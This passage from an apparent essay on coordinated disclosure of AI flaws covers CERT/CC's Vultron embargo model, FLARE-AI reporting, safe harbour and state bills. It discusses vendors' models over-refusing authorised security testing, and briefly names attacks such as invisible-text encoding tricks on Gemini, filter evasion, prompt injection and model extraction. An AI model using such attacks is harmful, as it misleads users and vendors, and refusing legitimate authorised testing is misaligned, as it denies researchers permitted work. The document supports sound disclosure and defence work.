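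A vendor can't prepare a fix before knowing of the flaw, or deploy the fix before it is ready. The facts about the vendor and its fix therefore allow only four combinations, and the other three facts allow eight, so a case with one vendor has 32 possible states. A case with three vendors has 4 × 4 × 4 × 8, or 512. Householder hopes that software can do some of the tracking, which seems reasonable for a coordinator with hundreds of open cases.

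Here is how the example might go if the finder tells A and a coordinator, and the coordinator discovers that B and C are also affected:

| Day | A | B | C | Embargo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Learns of the flaw | Doesn't know | Doesn't know | Proposed |
| 5 | Working on a fix | Accepts the report | Puts the report off | Agreed until day 90 |
| 20 | Fix live, says nothing | Working on a fix | Still putting it off | Holds |
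| 55 | Fix live | Fix live | Working on a fix | Holds |
| 70 | Publishes | Publishes | Switches the feature off | Ends, because a stranger posts a working attack |
| 130 | Fix live | Fix live | Fix live | Over |

A was right to protect its users on day 20, but it had to keep quiet about the fix until the embargo ended. The coordinator could see C's delay from day 5 and had plenty of time to press C for a stopgap before the stranger's post made one urgent.

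If nothing had leaked, the companies could have published on day 90, but nobody would have been obliged to. CERT/CC defines an embargo as a period of silence and doesn't expect everyone to publish together when it ends. C might well have chosen to say nothing, and its users would then have had to learn of the danger from the finder, the coordinator or one of C's competitors.

Vultron also treats duplicate reports differently from most reward programmes. CERT/CC's *Message Types* advises participants not to mark a duplicate as invalid, even if they then set it aside in favour of the original. A duplicate shows that somebody else has found the flaw, so the embargo may not last.

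The protocol gives the participants a common vocabulary and a record of who is causing delays, but it doesn't make C any faster. The 2022 version (0.4.0) was still an early proposal.

### What CERT/CC learned from machine-learning flaws

In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring and Householder (2021) asked what would happen if machine-learning flaws received CVE numbers, as ordinary software flaws do. They worked through each stage of handling a flaw, from discovery to response, and concluded that academic researchers knew the weaknesses of machine-learning algorithms well but had no clear way to reach the people who ran systems that used those algorithms. CVE numbers might connect the two groups, because security staff already watch for new ones.

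*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) found only one CVE number for a flaw in a machine-learning model as of September 2022. It covered a way to copy a company's spam filter and then get past it. Decisions about which flaws received numbers could also look arbitrary. Cattell and colleagues mention that CERT/CC published a notice about a flaw in Cylance's malware detector, but the flaw received no CVE number. Vendors have since issued CVE numbers for flaws in coding agents, where the harm resembles that of a conventional flaw.

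A coordinator can also contact only the companies it knows are affected, which was the problem with CERT/CC's notice about gradient descent. Even a company that wants to help may not know which models its suppliers use.

CERT's AI Security Incident Response Team has been fully operational since October 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*. It concentrates on AI systems that matter to defence and national security organisations. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads the team's work, told Carnegie Mellon University that people who find a flaw in one product often report it to that vendor without checking whether other vendors have the same weakness. Her team can look across products and issue a notice that reaches all the vendors. But Longpre and colleagues found in their FLARE-AI study that AI researchers were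 even less aware of coordinators such as CERT/CC than of the vendors' own channels.

#### An early report that few vendors answered

Boucher and colleagues told several vendors of commercial language models that a single hidden change to a text's encoding could mislead their products. According to Piao and colleagues, Boucher's group received little response, and most of the vendors made no fix at the time. The problem persisted, and a closely related attack using invisible text later worked on Gemini.

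*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* suggests that vendors might behave this way partly because, where no norms for disclosure exist, an organisation may prefer not to learn about flaws in its AI systems. This may be part of the explanation, but outsiders can't tell a vendor that doesn't want to know from one whose security inbox nobody reads. A coordinator could have helped with an unread inbox, but it probably couldn't have made an unwilling vendor fix anything.

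### The 2025 proposals and FLARE-AI

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposed three changes to how people report flaws in general-purpose AI. Its 34 authors include staff of Google, Microsoft and the main bug bounty platforms.

They want finders to use a standard report that identifies the system, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and names the policy the flaw violates. If the flaw concerns a model's outputs, the finder should also state how often the bad output appears. AI flaws are hard to confirm because outputs vary between runs, and a vendor's engineer who reads "12 of 200 attempts" would know how long to keep trying.

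They also want vendors to run disclosure programmes that cover safety problems as well as security flaws, with safe harbour for researchers who follow the rules. Many companies offer only an email address, so people who report flaws have no good way to stay anonymous while working with the vendor on a fix.

Finally, they call for shared infrastructure to distribute reports. Longpre and Appel describe a Disclosure Coordination Center that would send each report to the affected model developers, hosting services, app makers and government agencies, and to the public after a delay. For sensitive flaws, the center would set the delay and handle requests to extend it.

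FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting site that many of the same people released in 2026, implements the standard report and part of the distribution. Its designers first compared 12 existing reporting systems, whose forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Only three allowed anonymous reports, and eight coordinated with other organisations. They then consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. The finders wanted short forms, while the people who receive reports wanted long ones.

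The resulting form has up to 30 fields, six of them required, and shows only those relevant to the case. Some fields cover details that vendors often lack, such as whether the user reached Claude through Anthropic's website, its API or another company's product. The site then produces a file that other organisations' software can read. The finder can download it or have the site send it to any of dozens of developers, agencies and databases. One recipient is CERT/CC, whose staff review the report and, if they think it warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected vendors.

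There is little evidence so far that FLARE-AI works. Security researchers used early versions to report real flaws they had already found, and the designers fixed problems that came up, such as ambiguous terms and the lack of an "unknown" option. Nobody has yet measured whether the site leads to more reports, quicker triage or better coordination. Most of the experts consulted came from North America and Europe.

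FLARE-AI also does less than the proposed centre would. It stores no reports by default, which avoids creating a collection of unfixed flaws for attackers to steal, but also means it can't detect when two finders report the same flaw. It records when the finder intends to publish but doesn't negotiate an embargo. In one sample report, about extracting part of an OpenAI model, the finder plans to publish within 30 days. If that report went to ten recipients, they would all learn the plan without having agreed to it or promised to keep quiet. For a flaw that is easy to exploit, it seems safer to send the report to CERT/CC first and let its staff bring in the vendors.

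### Flaws that need no attacker

Cattell and colleagues argue that disclosure should cover more than security problems. They define a flaw as any unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated intent and scope. Under this definition, a hiring model that its maker calls unbiased would have a flaw if it marked down one group of applicants, even though nobody attacked it.

Cattell and colleagues propose that each vendor publish a detailed model card, which states what the system is for and what it can't do. A finder would submit examples that contradict the card. If the vendor rejected the report, the finder could appeal to an independent panel, which could examine confidential data that the vendor won't show the finder. Ordinary software vendors' own reward programmes have no such panel, but Cattell and colleagues think AI needs one because often only the vendor can verify the flaw.

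The main difficulty is that everyone expects a model to make some mistakes. Suppose a vendor states in a malware detector's model card that it will wrongly flag one harmless file in a thousand, and a finder submits 20 such errors. That matches the stated rate if the finder tested 20,000 harmless files, but it is ten times too high if the finder tested only 2,000. The 20 examples don't show which is the case, and a finder with an agenda can choose which ones to submit. A vendor can abuse the same uncertainty by rejecting a sound report on statistical grounds that nobody outside the company can check.

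The vendor also writes the model card that the panel judges it by, which gives the vendor a reason to be vague. Cattell and colleagues contrast the extensive card for Meta's Llama 2 with a sparse one for an early Mistral model, which Mistral meant other companies to adapt. The same behaviour could be a flaw in one model and within scope for the other. They propose that the card cover any use that becomes common, even if the vendor didn't plan for it, though someone would still have to decide which uses count as common.

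They tried the process at the DEF CON security conference in 2024, with model cards, statistical reports and a panel. Longpre and colleagues think this showed that structured outside testing is feasible at scale. However, a conference is an easier setting than a dispute with a company that has something to lose.

An embargo is also harder to justify for these flaws. Keeping a prompt injection secret denies it to attackers, but there is no attacker to guard against when a hiring model is biased, and the model keeps rejecting people every day. The vendor should get time to check the statistics, because a false accusation does real damage, but once it has confirmed the bias, the information is most useful to the affected applicants.

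### Testing a model against its terms of use

Researchers can test a downloaded model on their own machines, but to test a hosted model they must use the vendor's servers and accept the vendor's terms. Longpre and Appel note that these terms may prohibit "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", which, read broadly, cover much security research. A researcher who breaks the terms may lose their account and may be sued for breach of contract or, in some countries, accused of unauthorised access.

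Under the safe harbour that Longpre and Appel propose, a vendor promises not to take legal action against researchers unless there is evidence that they broke its rules for testing. A guide by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and its partners recommends disclosure programmes that let researchers report "without fear of undue legal action or retaliation". The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires software makers to have a process for coordinated disclosure, but this requirement does not in itself commit them to refrain from legal action against researchers who report flaws.

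A vendor's safe harbour has several gaps:

- It binds only that vendor. If A has promised not to sue, a researcher who tries the same attack on B needs B's promise too. Flaws that affect many companies, where outside testing is most useful, are therefore the ones that a single safe harbour covers worst.
- It can't bind a prosecutor, or another customer whose data turned up in the test.
- A promise not to sue doesn't necessarily stop an automated filter from closing the researcher's account halfway through.
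- It can't make illegal material legal. If an image model produces child sexual abuse material, merely keeping the evidence may be a crime. FLARE-AI refuses such material and directs the user to the proper authorities.

Brown and Jaycox explain that Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI has an exception for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic purposes, so journalists, academics and security researchers may also report vulnerabilities through the feedback buttons in Google's products. Google still prefers that they send a detailed report to its reward programme. The exception is useful because a researcher may need to request something the policy would otherwise prohibit. But permission under one policy is narrower than a promise not to sue, and a careful researcher would want both in writing.

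#### Ten state bills

*What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026) examined ten bills in seven US states, four of which had become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. All ten regulate the developers of large models. None creates an offence or liability for researchers, but none contains a safe harbour for good-faith research done with such a model either.

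Disclose.io worries about an indirect effect on people who use AI models to look for flaws. Michigan's bill would require developers to plan for a cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model", without distinguishing an attacker from someone testing a system with its owner's permission. That duty gives developers another reason to make their models refuse anything that resembles hacking. Connecticut's law avoids part of the problem by defining a cyberattack as access without authorisation, which excludes authorised tests.

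This concern is plausible, but Disclose.io itself calls it an inference. The bills apply to catastrophes, with thresholds such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and no ordinary security test comes near that. Developers were also refusing such requests before anyone drafted the bills. Showing that a law made things worse would require comparing refusals before and after it took effect.

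### Why vendors keep limits

Vendors have some good reasons to put conditions on a safe harbour. An attacker and a researcher may send a model identical prompts, and anyone a vendor catches can claim to have been doing research, so a safe harbour without conditions would protect attackers too. A vendor can reduce this risk by requiring researchers to use their own accounts, stop when they see other people's data and report promptly. It could also require them to register first, but researchers who need a vendor's permission are less independent, and some would lose the anonymity they want.

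Limits on automated requests protect vendors from high costs and from competitors who try to copy a model through its answers. Of the disclosure policies that Piao and colleagues studied, nearly all that mention model theft accept reports of it. But demonstrating such a theft usually takes many automated requests, which the limits can block. A vendor could resolve this by allowing a fixed number of these requests to anyone who follows its testing rules.

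A broader scope would also bring in more reports that are hard to judge, as Google found with jailbreaks. A vendor with a small security team may reasonably want to deal with stolen data before complaints about biased answers, provided it tells people where else to send the complaints.

The case for keeping reports from competitors is the weakest. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with each other, even when their models could plausibly have the same flaw. Sharing has risks, because a report may reveal how a vendor's defences work and a careless competitor could leak it. A vendor can reduce these risks by passing on the attack without describing its own defences, and a coordinator can handle the exchange. If the vendor tells nobody, the finder has to contact every other company, and may have no legal protection when checking which of them are affected.
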